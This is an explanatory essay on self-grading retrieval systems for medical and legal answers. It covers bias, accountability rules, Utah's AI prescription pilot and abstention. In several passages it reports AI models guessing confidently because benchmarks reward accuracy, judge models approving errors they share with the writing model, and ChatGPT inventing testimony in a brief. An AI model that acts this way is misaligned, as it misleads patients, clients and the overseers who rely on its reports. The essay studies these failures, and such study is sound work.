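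A RAG system that retrieves full papers is unlikely to cite nonexistent ones, since an invented paper has no text to retrieve. In one test, the smaller version of OpenScholar cited no nonexistent papers, while models without retrieval invented at least 78% of the papers they cited.

False claims are more dangerous because a system can retrieve text that supports them. If a study finds that a drug slows a disease in mice, an AI-written review might say only that the drug slows the disease. Once the review is indexed, another system can retrieve it, repeat the claim and cite the review correctly. A check that the source supports the claim will pass, since the review does make it. If several reviews repeat the claim, a system that looks for agreement between sources will find agreement, although all of them rest on the same mistake.

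OpenScholar ranks papers with more citations higher, which normally helps it find important work but would also favour an error that many papers had repeated. Developers also train new models on the same open archives, so a judge model may learn the error and then fail to notice it in an answer.

How often erroneous claims spread this way is unknown, and people were spreading them like this long before AI. But a self-evaluating system is especially vulnerable because it checks claims against the same literature that the errors have entered, whereas a new experiment or a proof checker doesn't rely on that literature.

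### Where self-checking succeeds

The checks in this section differ in cost, in whether they rely on a model's judgment, and in what a pass establishes.

| Check | Cost | Relies on a model's judgment | What a pass establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | Low, once the proof is in formal language | No | The formal statement is true, given the axioms |
| Comparison with random genes | Low | No | Chance is an unlikely explanation for the pattern in those data |
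| New experiment | High | No | The prediction held under the conditions tested |
| Link test | Very low | No | The web address works |
| Title search | Low | Little | Some database lists the title |
| Judge model reading the sources | Low | Yes | The sources appear to support the claim |

Premise 4 holds where the outside check is easy to run, is independent of the model, and tests the claim itself. Proof checking meets all three conditions. A link test is easy to run and independent, but it doesn't test the claim. An experiment does, but it is impractical to run one for every answer. A judge model that reads the sources is easy to run, but it can make the same mistakes as the writing model, and its judgments are only as reliable as those sources.

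These conditions apply to individual claims as well as whole fields, so a research group could split the checking of a single report between programs and scientists. Programs could rerun the calculations, test the links and look up each paper's retraction status without an expert. The scientists could then spend their time on the interpretations, where Kosmos was wrong in 8 of 19 cases.

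## Bias in the sources, the search and the grading

Premise 5 begins with the claim that the remaining errors are fairly spread. A high average doesn't establish this. Suppose a hospital's system answers 1,000 questions, and 100 of them come from patients who write in Polish:

| Patients | Questions | Wrong answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish speakers | 100 | 20 | 80% |
| Everyone else | 900 | 30 | 96.7% |
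| All | 1,000 | 50 | 95% |

The Polish speakers ask 10% of the questions but get 40% of the wrong answers, and their risk of a wrong answer is six times as high as everyone else's. An expert who checked 100 answers at random would see about ten from this group. The chance that all ten would be right is roughly one in nine, so the hospital could miss the problem.

### Gaps in the sources

A retrieval system's answers reflect the gaps in its documents. For example, trials that find no benefit are less likely to be published. Suppose ten trials test a drug and three find a benefit, but journals publish only those three and one of the others. A search then finds three studies in favour and one against. An answer that recommends the drug will be well supported by the retrieved passages, and nothing in them will show that six trials are missing.

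Hospital records pose a different problem because they include doctors' unfair decisions. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) reviews evidence that racial and ethnic minority patients in the United States receive less pain treatment than White patients. In one emergency department study it cites, 45% of women received an opioid, compared with 56% of men with similar pain scores. A system trained on recorded treatments, as RSIMed is trained on recorded diagnoses, would be rewarded for repeating these decisions.

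Models also favour research that is free to read and already widely cited. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) examined the genuine references that ten models produced. Between 77% and 92% were open access, compared with about 50–55% of published research. The median reference had between 359 and 1,132 citations, depending on the model, while the median paper in the fields studied had 50 to 100.

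Limited access to court opinions weakens even the best legal citation checkers. Liu and colleagues point out that US court opinions are public but often not free. The official federal system charges by the page, and commercial databases can charge up to $100 per search. The free alternative, CourtListener, is incomplete and doesn't record whether a case is still good law. Almost 20% of the opinions that the checkers retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers.

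This weaker checking mostly harms people without lawyers. A large law firm can pay for a database that has the page numbers and later history of each case. People who represent themselves usually can't, and Liu and colleagues consider them the most likely to rely on AI for drafting. If they file a false citation, the court may fine them or dismiss their case. Their lack of access is partly a policy choice. Canada has a free database, CanLII, that is generally complete for cases after 2001, and one tribunal remarked that checking whether a case exists takes only "a simple search on CanLII".

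### Preferences in the search

A search program can also rank some documents too low to be used. *Enhancing Multilingual RAG Systems with Debiased Language Preference-Guided Query Fusion* (2026) found that search models are strongly biased toward English documents, often ranking them above documents in the language of the question.

This may be sensible when the best evidence is in English, but *MLAIRE* (2026) found that models answer non-English questions less accurately from English passages than from passages with the same meaning in the user's language. *Linguistic Nepotism* (2025) found that models were generally worse at citing the relevant document when it was in another language and an irrelevant one was in English. A Polish patient's answer could therefore become less accurate both when the system chooses sources and when it writes from them.

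Some search models also rank machine-written text above human-written text with the same meaning. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 search models on pairs of such passages. The five models trained mainly on relevance labels ranked the machine-written version higher on nearly every dataset. Results for the other eight were mixed.

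Human relevance labels seem to introduce this bias unintentionally. In a widely used training set, the passages that people had marked as relevant were also more fluent on average, so a search model could learn to treat fluency as a sign of relevance. This would favour machine-written text, which is usually fluent. When the researchers trained three of the other search models on these labels, all three shifted towards machine-written text.

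Prestige has a similar effect. *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation* (Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models to recommend one of ten computer science papers, then swapped details such as the authors, journal and citation count between high-status and low-status papers, leaving the titles and abstracts alone. The recommendation changed 39% of the time. Prestige may not explain all of these changes, because models change some answers even when the question stays the same, but the changes tended to favour papers with the more prestigious details.

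### Answers that change with the patient

The largest study of how models respond to a patient's background appeared in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. Mount Sinai researchers gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, repeating each with 32 different patient backgrounds but the same medical details, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations (*Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*, 2025). The models recommended scans such as CT or MRI more often for high-income patients, and more often advised no further tests for low-income patients.

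UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias* adds that models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments for patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with GPT-5 in *New Model, Old Risks?* and found that the newer model had not solved the problem. GPT-5 recommended mental health screening in every case for several LGBTQIA+ labels, while GPT-4o had done so in 41% to 73% of comparable cases.

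Young and Matthews reached a more reassuring result in November 2026. They gave 17 models written cases of patients in pain and varied only the patient's race and sex, either by stating them or by changing the name. After they corrected for the number of tests, none of the 1,386 comparisons showed a reliable difference. A few differences passed a weaker test within single models, and all of those favoured Black patients. Changing the patient's identity changed a model's answer barely more often than asking the same question again did.

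These findings are compatible because the studies covered different decisions and groups. Young and Matthews did not vary income, housing or sexual orientation, and did not ask about mental health. They also cite an audit of emergency triage in which homelessness, psychiatric history and substance use led to harmful changes in priority, but race, language and insurance did not. Current models may therefore treat Black and White patients in pain alike but still treat a homeless patient worse.

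The choice of model mattered much more than the patient's identity. For the same White male patients, one model recommended the higher opioid dose in 6% of its responses and another in 93%. Two hospitals using different models could therefore give their patients very different care, even if each hospital treated every group equally.

None of these tests involved retrieval, and the evidence on whether it helps is mixed:

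- Parihar and Cheng (2026), in *Evaluating Social Bias in RAG Systems*, found that retrieval reduced stereotyped answers for nine of ten kinds of bias, including race, gender and religion. But when the model also reasoned step by step, its overall bias score rose from 2.8 without retrieval to about 3.5 with it. Many self-evaluating systems ask for such reasoning so that they can grade it.
- *Fairness Testing in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reports that irrelevant demographic details changed the retrieved material enough to count as unfair in 28.5% of tests. Details about race caused almost half of the violations.
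- Ji, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *Bias Evaluation and Mitigation in Retrieval-Augmented Medical Question-Answering Systems*, tested medical questions. For one model, accuracy differed by 13 percentage points between the best-served and worst-served groups. However, its average accuracy was only 18.7% on questions with four options, which is worse than guessing, so the gap says little about a system that a hospital might use.

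The first two studies used small models and did not test medical advice. Whether retrieval makes a current medical system fairer is still an open question.

### How self-grading can hide a gap

A grader usually sees one answer at a time, which makes unequal treatment hard to detect. Recommending a mental health assessment might seem reasonable for a gay patient with chest pain who reports feeling anxious. The recommendation looks unfair only when the grader knows that the same system didn't make it for a straight patient with the same symptoms. Somebody has to submit both versions of the case and compare the answers to find the difference.

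Grading only the answer or only the reasons can also miss bias. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) points out that a model may add stereotyped assumptions to its explanation, for instance about whether a patient takes their medicine, without changing its final answer. When Jinadu and colleagues told models to ignore prestige, the models mentioned it much less in their reasons, but it still affected many of their choices. A judge that read only the reasons would have overestimated the improvement.

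Judges may also be less accurate in some languages. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues, 2026) compared a judge model with medical experts on 743 answers in Polish. The judge accepted 270 and the experts 220. Kappa, a measure of agreement, was 0.65 between the judge and the experts. It was 0.92 among the experts, after the researchers excluded one who disagreed with the rest. A senior physician reviewed some of the disagreements between the judge and the experts, whose causes included invented medical terms, some of them part Polish and part English, and real terms used wrongly.

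A judge can be reliable in a language other than English. Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, found that the best judge agreed with the consensus of ten physicians almost as well as a typical physician did (kappa 0.69 versus 0.71). The two studies used different judges and questions, so the contrast can't be attributed to language alone. A hospital that serves Polish speakers would need to test its judge in Polish.

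Suppose the judge in the hospital example catches 84% of errors in answers to most patients but only 40% in answers to Polish speakers, because it misinterprets some Polish terms in the same way as the model that wrote the answers. It rejects 10% of correct answers for all patients.

| | Polish speakers | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before grading | 80% | 96.7% |
| Share of answers the judge accepts | 84% | 87.5% |
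| Wrong among accepted answers | 14.3% | 0.6% |

Grading helps both groups and raises overall accuracy from 95% to 98%. But accepted answers given to Polish speakers are now more than 20 times as likely to be wrong as those given to other patients, up from six times before grading. The judge's grades also make the groups look similar, since it accepts 84% of answers in one and 87.5% in the other. If it had caught 84% of errors in both groups, it would have accepted only 75% of the answers to Polish speakers, and that lower rate might have alerted the hospital.

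Training on these grades could make the gap permanent. If a developer trained the model on the accepted answers, about one in seven of the examples from Polish speakers would contain a mistake, compared with fewer than one in a hundred for everyone else.

Researchers have tested parts of this mechanism separately. Experiments on general questions have shown that judges tend to approve mistakes they share with the writing model, and the medical studies above have measured differences between groups. Training can also create biased associations without any self-grading. *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (2026) found that about two thirds of the demographic associations in an older medical model conflicted with its training data. No experiment seems to have trained a medical or legal retrieval system on its own grades and measured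 the errors for each group before and after.

### Whether experts are fairer

Human experts are biased too, so it would be unreasonable to reject a system for a bias smaller than theirs. The pain studies give this argument some support. For decades, doctors have treated minority patients' pain less than White patients', and the models that Young and Matthews tested showed no such pattern. But Young and Matthews did not give doctors the same cases, and doctors might do better on a short written case than in a crowded emergency department.

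*When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) directly compared models with experts, though in choosing papers rather than treating patients. Eleven models wrote short reviews, each time citing up to 10 of 30 papers drawn at random from a set of 120. The researchers hid the citation counts and journals and replaced the authors' names. Eight experts chose from the same groups of 30 for 53 of the 120 tasks.

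Depending on the model, the most-cited tenth of the papers received between 23% and 30% of the citations, compared with the 15.6% expected if the models had chosen at random. Models from different companies favoured much the same papers. On the experts' 53 tasks, the top tenth received 18.9% of the experts' choices, almost exactly the 18.7% expected by chance.

In this comparison, the experts spread their attention more evenly. But the papers covered a single topic in computer science, and one person completed most of the experts' tasks. The models may have favoured the same papers because those papers were better, although experts who recognised that quality should have favoured them too. The researchers repeated the exercise over 12 rounds, adding the models' own articles to the pool. The preference neither weakened nor strengthened, which is some evidence that it does not grow automatically,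 but the researchers did not retrain the models between rounds.

Other evidence on citations favours AI. *Who Gets Cited?* (2025) describes research in which models showed less ethnic, gender and country bias than human authors. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026) found that scientists who use language models cite more books and more recent, less-cited work. These scientists could still reject a model's suggestions, so the result supports using AI with an expert more than letting it work alone.

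### Remedies that researchers have measured

Instructing the model to be fair is the simplest remedy, but it is unreliable. In the *Nature Medicine* study, according to UCSF, instructions reduced bias in 67% of GPT-4o's cases. When Jinadu and colleagues told models to ignore fame and citation counts, three leading models became more sensitive to prestige.

Ji and colleagues asked the same question about patients of different races and genders and took the most common answer. This cut the gap between groups from 13 points to 7 and raised accuracy from 18.7% to 22.9%. The method requires several queries per answer, and it could do harm where the differences between patients matter medically. For example, a system that took a vote between pregnant and non-pregnant versions of a patient might recommend a drug that is unsafe in pregnancy.

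Using models from several companies helps less than one might expect. In the citation experiment, the best mixture of the eleven models kept 55% of the excess concentration, because the models shared most of their preferences. Changes to the search look more promising. Huang and colleagues reduced the preference for machine-written text by choosing training examples that were more balanced in qualities such as fluency, and *MLAIRE* reports better answers when a passage in the user's language replaces an English one.

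A method that reduces bias overall can still increase it in medicine. *Topic-Level Fairness in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a method that halved the overall gap between groups, from 0.0169 to 0.0083. The gap narrowed in eight of nine topics but grew in medicine, from 0.0046 to 0.0058. A hospital that read only the overall result would have expected an improvement. The increase is tiny, though, and the questions were about people's biographies, such as who died of a stroke, rather than about treatment.

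## Who is accountable when no expert has checked the answer

The rest of premise 5 is that someone answers for the errors that remain. Answering for an error can mean three things. Someone may be able to explain how the system reached its answer, for example from a log of its searches and grades. Someone may have a duty to check the answer before anyone relies on it. Or someone may be liable, meaning they must compensate the person the error harmed.

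Each can exist without the others. A system can log every search even if nobody reads the log. A court can fine a lawyer for an unchecked citation that harmed no one, and a carmaker can be liable for a faulty brake that its inspectors examined carefully.

### One wrong answer and five parties

Suppose a clinic lets a self-evaluating retrieval system renew prescriptions without a doctor reviewing each one. A woman in early pregnancy requests a renewal of lisinopril, a blood pressure drug that can harm a fetus. The system doesn't check whether she is pregnant. It retrieves a sound guideline that recommends lisinopril for adults with high blood pressure, its judge model classifies the renewal as supported by the guideline, and the pharmacy supplies the drug. If the baby is harmed, everyone involved can offer a defence.

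| Party | Defence | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The contract told the clinic to supervise the system | The developer built a system that never asks about pregnancy |
| Publisher of the guideline | The guideline was correct and gave no advice about this patient | Little, unless the guideline left out a warning it should have had |
| Clinic | It used the product as instructed | It decided that no doctor would review the renewals |
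| Doctor named on the prescription | The doctor never saw the request | The doctor agreed to be named on prescriptions without reading them |
| Patient | She didn't know that her pregnancy mattered | She accepted terms that told her to report changes in her health |

The guideline's publisher would have a strong defence even if the guideline had been wrong. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became so ill after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia that they needed liver transplants. A US appeals court held that the publisher was not liable and had no duty to investigate the book's accuracy. Self-grading systems judge their answers against the sources they retrieve, but the publishers of those sources rarely guarantee their accuracy.

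The chain is much shorter when a doctor renews the prescription personally. Jaiswal and colleagues point out that a patient can then turn to a named clinician with a licence, a licensing board and an insurer. Their article in *JAMA Internal Medicine* is the basis for much of Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026).

### Courts and the lawyer who signs

US courts avoid most of this confusion by holding the lawyer who signs a filing responsible for its contents, whatever software was used to write it. In September 2026, the New Mexico Supreme Court fined Stephen Aarons $5,000 and held him in contempt over a brief in a murder appeal. According to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*, the brief contained police testimony and witnesses that ChatGPT had invented. ChatGPT did this even though Aarons had given it a transcript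 and other case materials, expecting "a bulletproof summary".

The court also said it would refer Aarons to a disciplinary board. None of this compensates his client, who is serving a life sentence and whose appeal has passed to a public defender. The court enforced the duty to check, but the case leaves open whether anyone would be liable if the brief had damaged the appeal.

Being short of time does not remove the duty to check a filing. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a Delaware federal case in which a magistrate judge found that three attorneys had broken professional rules over a brief with AI-generated false authorities. The judge issued $3,000 sanctions against only two of them. The third, a Delaware lawyer acting as local counsel for the main legal team, had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors.

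Penalties also tend to fall on individuals. Bureau of AI's *Delaware Chancery Court fined a Richards Layton & Finger attorney $2,500* describes a separate case in which the court fined the lawyer who had failed to verify a brief but decided not to penalise the firm. This gives each lawyer a reason to be careful, but gives a firm less reason to ask whether its lawyers have enough time to check what its software produces.

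The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024), which is advisory, explains how existing professional rules apply to generative AI. Lawyers must review a model's work, including the citations, and correct any errors before submitting it to a court. For other work, the amount of checking depends on the tool and the task, and a lawyer can sometimes meet the duty to check by testing the tool instead of reading every answer. For example, a lawyer who has tested a tool on a sample of contracts and found its summaries accurate may not need to read every contract in a larger set.

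Demir describes more explicit rules for court documents that two states are considering. The State Bar of California has proposed requiring lawyers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate, but had not adopted the change by October 2026. In June, the Texas Supreme Court gave preliminary approval to a rule under which anyone who signs a filing represents that its citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated. The difference could matter because many errors that reach the courts involve a real case that does not support the claim. California's proposal clearly covers that mistake, but the Texas rule might not, since misreading a case may not count as fabrication.

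These rules work less well for people without lawyers, who sign their own filings. Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026) describes a database in which they account for 81% of Canadian decisions about AI-fabricated citations. They have the duty to check their citations and are harmed by any errors, but often can't tell a good citation from a bad one. The rules also apply only to filed documents. If a tenant acts on a system's wrong answer about a deadline, there is no signature and no court to notice the mistake.

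### Medical software that a clinician can review

In the United States, whether medical software counts as a regulated device depends partly on whether a professional can check its advice. Software for health professionals is exempt if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals, it must work with medical information such as patient records and guidelines, and it must support a professional's decisions. It must also let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so they do not have to rely primarily on the software.

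The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its guidance on these conditions in January 2026. It wants developers to explain in plain language how the software works and what data it depends on, and to tell the professional about missing information that could affect the advice. A retrieval system that links each claim to a source seems well suited to meeting the last condition. But that condition is about what the software enables a doctor to do, so a product could meet it even if most doctors never opened the links.

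A system that treats patients with no professional involved cannot qualify, because nobody is there to review the basis of its advice. Software that advises patients directly doesn't qualify either. If such a system counts as a device, its developer may have to show the FDA that it is safe and effective, although the agency can choose not to enforce its rules for low-risk products. In principle, a developer that removes the doctor therefore takes on more responsibility. A state that waives its own licensing rules still cannot waive this federal law.

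### High-risk uses under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act sets special duties for uses of AI that it classes as high-risk. In health, these include software that needs an outside body's approval under EU medical device law, and systems used for emergency triage or to decide who is eligible for public healthcare. In justice, they include systems that help judges research the facts and the law or apply the law to a case, and similar systems used in arbitration. A law firm's own research tool is generally outside this category, so these duties would not apply if it gave a wrong answer about a client's deadline.

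Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep technical documentation, build in automatic logging, and design the system so that people can oversee and stop it. They must also help those people stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. Organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For most of the listed uses, anyone seriously affected by a decision can ask for an explanation of the system's role in it.

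The Act therefore deals mainly with explanation and the duty to check. It does not require an expert to approve every answer, and it does not specify who compensates a patient.

These duties were due to apply to the listed uses, such as triage and assistance to judges, from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone them until 2 December 2027. They also moved the date for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. A hospital that introduces an autonomous system before the relevant date must comply with existing law on medical devices, data protection and professional conduct, but not yet with the Act's rules on human oversight.

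### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah is testing how far AI can replace doctors in renewing prescriptions. Since January 2026, its residents have been able to ask an AI service called Doctronic to renew any of about 190 drugs for $4. The aim is for the service to act without a doctor. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which both sides signed in October 2025. The system looks up the patient's prescription, asks about side effects, other medicines and changes in health, and applies clinical guidelines. A judge model reviews every conversation, so the system grades its own work, although the agreement does not describe a RAG system in the strict sense.

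The agreement reduces the doctors' review in stages. They check every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reaches the pharmacy, and every renewal for the next 1,000 patients after it does. From then on, they review a monthly sample of 5% to 10% of renewals, plus the cases the system refers to them.

A sample of that size may be slow to reveal problems. Doctronic received 2,317 requests between January and September, according to Nonalgorithmic, or about 257 a month. If each had led to a renewal, the monthly sample would contain between 13 and 26 of them. If 1% of renewals were unsafe, a month's sample would have a 77% to 88% chance of including no unsafe ones.

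Eleven of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot. The state refused in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), arguing that a licensed physician was still reviewing every refill decision and the program was therefore "already operating safely at the standard of care". That was a fair reply in April 2026, but it doesn't support the pilot's later stages, because the pilot is designed to remove that review. Doctors were still reviewing every order in July, as Perrone reported in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), though the company expected to move to fully automated refills soon.

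The agreement makes Doctronic "fully responsible" for monitoring and operating the service and protects the state's agencies from the cost of claims. Injured patients keep any legal remedies they already had. The state will not take licensing action against a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on an AI-handled renewal, as long as the doctor had no direct contact with the patient. This is fair to the doctor, who never saw the case, but it means patients can no longer tell from the name on a prescription who checked it.

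An injured patient could find it hard to get compensation. Jaiswal and colleagues report that Doctronic's terms of service cap damages, require individual arbitration, and deny that the service creates a doctor–patient relationship. Doctronic has malpractice insurance that covers its AI, but Michelle Mello, a law professor quoted in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, notes that courts have not worked out who is liable, "mostly because they have not been asked to yet". She also considers most of the drugs low-risk.

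The explanation available for a decision is also incomplete. Doctronic promised to log every decision point, but the agreement exempts its AI from the usual requirement that telehealth providers keep medical records and give patients access to them. A log also can't contain facts that the system never had. Some of the drugs require blood tests for safe use, and Jaiswal and colleagues found nothing in the public documents to show that the system has access to laboratory results or doctors' notes. The system asks patients whether they have had the right tests, but a patient who has been tested may not know that the result was abnormal.

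### An AI law firm and an AI arbitrator

In 2025, England's Solicitors Regulation Authority authorised Garfield AI, a law firm that uses a language model to help businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court. The regulator settled who was responsible before the service opened. Named solicitors are accountable to it for what the system produces, and the firm must carry professional insurance like any other law firm. Clients approve each step, and one of the founders planned to check every output at first and only a sample later.

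A client who receives a bad letter therefore knows whom to blame and can expect an insurer to pay a valid claim, whether or not a solicitor read it. But the regulator noted that the system would not propose case law, because of the risk of hallucination. Garfield is a useful model for assigning responsibility, but it doesn't show that a system could safely do legal research alone.

The American Arbitration Association, a private body that resolves disputes outside court, introduced an AI arbitrator in November 2025. The system was first used for construction disputes that the parties agree to settle on documents alone. It summarises each side's case, lets the parties correct the summary, and drafts a decision. A human arbitrator then reviews the draft, changes it if necessary, and signs it.

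The losing party gets written reasons and the name of the person who made the decision, but has little protection if that person approves a mistake. US law gives arbitrators broad immunity from lawsuits over their decisions. Courts can overturn an award for reasons such as corruption or evident bias, but generally not because the arbitrator misread a contract. These limits also apply to ordinary arbitration, and the parties agreed to arbitrate. But when a model drafts the decision, the parties' protection against mistakes depends heavily on how critically the arbitrator reads the draft.

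### Whether reviewers notice mistakes

A reviewer's signature establishes who is responsible, but the reviewer may still have missed the error. The clinical officers in Nairobi, for example, kept potentially harmful AI advice out of their final notes in only about 42% of cases.

Experience only partly protects experts from being misled by wrong suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists classify breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Some suggestions were deliberately wrong. The most experienced radiologists classified 82% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. Among the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

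Doctors also follow wrong advice from language models. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) describes an experiment in which 44 doctors, all trained in using AI, received six written cases with ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Those doctors scored about 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with about 85% for the others. Both experiments included far more errors than a good system would make. In practice, errors may be even easier to miss, because a reviewer who has approved 200 sound answers in a row has little reason to expect a bad one.

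Automation bias also makes Utah's results harder to interpret. Doctronic says its system agrees with doctors 97% of the time, but the doctors were reviewing decisions the AI had already made. Some may have agreed only because they saw no obvious reason to object. A better test would have doctors decide before seeing the AI's answer.

It also matters who does the reviewing. The doctors whose reviews produced the first five months of results worked with Doctronic (Fierce Healthcare, *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*). The state has since started its own review with ten volunteer clinicians. Nonalgorithmic reports that 13 of the reviewed renewals raised safety concerns and that two physicians disagreed with the AI on each of them. Utah's newer health pilots include outside evaluators (Stevens, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside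 evaluators*, 2026).

### Whether insurance and audits could replace the reviewer

Some people think accountability requires a human professional. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, urged Utah not to let AI practise medicine independently "absent clear physician accountability". It argues that software holds no licence and has no professional duties, so companies can avoid the liability that doctors face.

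Compensation is also a poor substitute for a professional who might have prevented the harm. A doctor can refuse to renew a drug, ask an unexpected question, or notice that a patient looks unwell. Alan Smith, the family physician who chairs Utah's licensing board, told the Associated Press that he often finds a patient's medical history or situation has changed after six months.

The opposing view is that a human reviewer can become a scapegoat. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed for a system they had little control over, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. A doctor who has two minutes per case and sees only the system's summary is in roughly this position. Punishing that doctor does not fix the system, whereas a company that had to pay for every injury would have a reason to fix it.

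Under this second approach, strict liability would make the company pay for harm even if nobody was careless, insurance would ensure that it had the money, and outside audits would look for errors that nobody had reported. Two existing schemes are partial precedents, since neither requires the injured person to prove that anyone was at fault. The United States compensates people injured by certain vaccines from a tax on each dose, and New Zealand compensates patients for injuries caused by treatment.

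The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies strict liability to software, including AI, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the developer was careless, and a court can presume a defect when the technology makes one too difficult to prove. The directive covers only death, injury, damaged property and lost data, so a patient harmed by a wrong dose could use it, but a client who lost a lawsuit because of a wrong deadline could not. Strict liability is therefore a more promising substitute for expert review in medicine than in law, where most of the harm is financial.

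How well liability works depends on how many injured people receive compensation. Suppose expert review costs $20 per answer and catches half of the harmful errors, each of which causes $50,000 of damage. If one answer in 1,000 is harmful, review prevents an average of $25 of damage per answer. A company that had to pay for all the damage would save money by hiring reviewers. But if only one injured person in ten made a successful claim, review would reduce its payouts by only $2.50 per answer, so the company would save money by dropping the reviewers. If damages were capped at $10,000, review would reduce payouts by only $5 per answer, even if every injured person claimed successfully.

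Claims may be especially rare when no expert is involved, because patients often can't tell that an answer was wrong. A woman whose blood pressure drug harmed her baby might never learn that renewing her prescription was a mistake. Insurers would then see few claims and charge low premiums, which would make the system look safer than it was. Audits could correct this only if they looked for injuries among patients who had not complained, which takes expert time.

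The case for having a reviewer check every answer is therefore weaker than it first appears, because reviewers miss many errors and the English arrangement holds a named person accountable without requiring such checks. But liability can't replace review while companies can limit their liability in their terms of service, as Doctronic does. A state that wanted to rely on liability instead of review would have to forbid such terms.

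## Declining to answer and limiting the error rate

Expert review of every answer is too expensive, and liability helps only after a mistake has harmed someone. Abstention is a safeguard that works before anyone relies on an answer. The system answers only when its evidence is good enough and otherwise passes the question to a person. Experts then spend their time on the doubtful questions, provided that the system can identify them.

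### What abstention costs

Three numbers describe how well a system abstains: its coverage, or the share of questions it answers; the number of wrong answers it gives; and the number of needless abstentions, which are questions it declined but would have answered correctly.

Suppose a hospital's system drafts answers to 100 questions and attaches a confidence to each. It is well calibrated, so answers with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. It has 95% confidence in 40 answers, 80% in another 40, and 50% in the last 20. The hospital can choose how confident the system must be before it answers:

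| Confidence required | Coverage | Wrong answers given | Needless abstentions | Wrong among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 20 | 0 | 20% |
| 75% | 80% | 10 | 10 | 12.5% |
| 90% | 40% | 2 | 42 | 5% |

The strictest rule removes nine tenths of the errors, but doctors must then deal with 60 questions, including 42 that the system would have answered correctly.

Abstention also does little to prevent mistakes that a model makes confidently. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that not every wrong answer is a guess, since models also repeat common human misconceptions.

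### Why models guess

Many models rarely decline to answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, attribute much of this to the tests developers use. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is only 20% sure earns an average of 0.2 points by guessing and nothing by admitting doubt. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for admitting doubt, and the tenth gave only partial credit. Retrieval doesn't remove this incentive, because guessing still scores better when the search fails.

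*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the work, gives an example from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three quarters of them wrong. It still had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often abstained.

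They propose that tests penalise wrong answers and state the penalty in the question. If a model should answer only when its chance of being right is above t, the penalty should be t ÷ (1 − t) points. For a threshold of 75%, that is 3 points. A model with a probability p of being right can then expect this score from answering:

expected score = p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3

At 90% confidence the expected score is 0.6, so the model should answer. At 60% it is −0.6, so the model should abstain, which scores zero.

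Kalai and colleagues also tried a simple form of self-grading on four leading models of 2025. Each model answered 4,326 SimpleQA questions twice, judged whether its two answers were consistent, and abstained if they were not. This reduced both wrong and right answers for every model, so a developer comparing the versions by accuracy would have rejected the safer version, which abstained. The experiment shows that scoring by accuracy rewards guessing, but it does not measure how much of the guessing in current models results from such scoring.

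Developers can reward models during training for saying "I don't know." *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards of this kind cut wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. Instructions to abstain can also help. In a 50-question test in *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026), such instructions stopped two older models from answering when they should have declined, but the models also declined 10% of the questions they could have answered.

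### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis tests models on factual questions about health, law and four other fields. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and refusals. It therefore measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer.

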